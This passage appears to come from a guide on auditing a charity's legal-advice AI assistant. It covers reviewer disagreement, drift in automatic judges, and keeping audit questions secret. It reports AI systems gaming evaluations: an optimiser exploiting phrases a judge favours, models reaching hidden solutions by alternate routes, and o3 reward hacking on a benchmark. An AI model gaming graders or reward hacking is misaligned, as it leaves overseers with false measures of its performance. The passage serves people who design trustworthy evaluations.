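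When reviewers disagree, an audit should publish the range of their results. If one lawyer finds failures in 4% of answers and another in 9%, the charity should see both figures and some of the disputed answers. Both figures are well above the 2% limit, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If one were above the limit and the other below, the definition of failure would probably need rewriting before the next audit.

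Automatic judges can drift, as Naboulsi's did partway through his study. The simplest protection is to submit the same hundred labelled answers every month and see whether the verdicts change. This check detects changes in the judge but not in the answers being audited, so the auditor still needs a fresh random sample. Readjusting the judge afterwards may not fully repair it. In an experiment described in *PromptOps* (2026), researchers kept adjusting a judge's prompt, then changed the mix of material it scored. All twelve versions of the method lost some of their advantage over a fixed prompt, and further adjustment restored only part of it.

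### Keeping the audit from becoming a target

If the charity's funding depends on the audit, the team will be under pressure to optimise for the audit result, as with any other metric. The team doesn't need to know the audit's weaknesses to exploit them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automatic optimiser learned to use the phrases that a judge favoured, without being directed to them. Similarly, after the researchers tuned the judge on ten labelled cases, it fitted those cases better than it fitted human judgement in general.

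An audit question stops being a fair test once somebody has used it to improve the assistant or the judge. The housing team should still fix the faults the auditor finds, but correcting only the exact answers in the report isn't enough. Luo and colleagues blocked some of the routes models had used to reach hidden solutions and found that the same information could still be available by another route. They recommend rerunning the models on the repaired task and re-examining any new passes. The team could do the same with new questions about the same area of law.

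Keeping questions secret slows this process. Luo and colleagues cite an audit of OpenAI's o3 model that found reward hacking in 30.4% of runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another. One possible reason for the difference is that the model could see how the first benchmark calculated its score. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Keeping a test secret also stops outsiders from finding its mistakes. *Veritas* could examine about 43,000 lines of checking code for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam because the tasks were public. It confirmed that the checks for 27 of them accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. If the tasks had been secret, people would probably have kept trusting the scores based on those checks.

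In Gujarat, the auditors knew how often repeat visits would happen but not where or when, which is a workable compromise. The charity can likewise publish its definition of failure, its sampling method, the number of answers and the judge's measured error rates. It should keep the questions, the altered pages and the planted errors secret until the audit is over.

The auditor can publish a hash of the question file beforehand to show that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Naboulsi published one for his 900 questions before testing any model on them. A hash can't show that the questions are good, so outsiders still need to see them eventually. The charity might replace a third of them every quarter and publish the old ones with the lawyer's verdicts. The team can then train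 freely on the published questions, because no later audit will use them.
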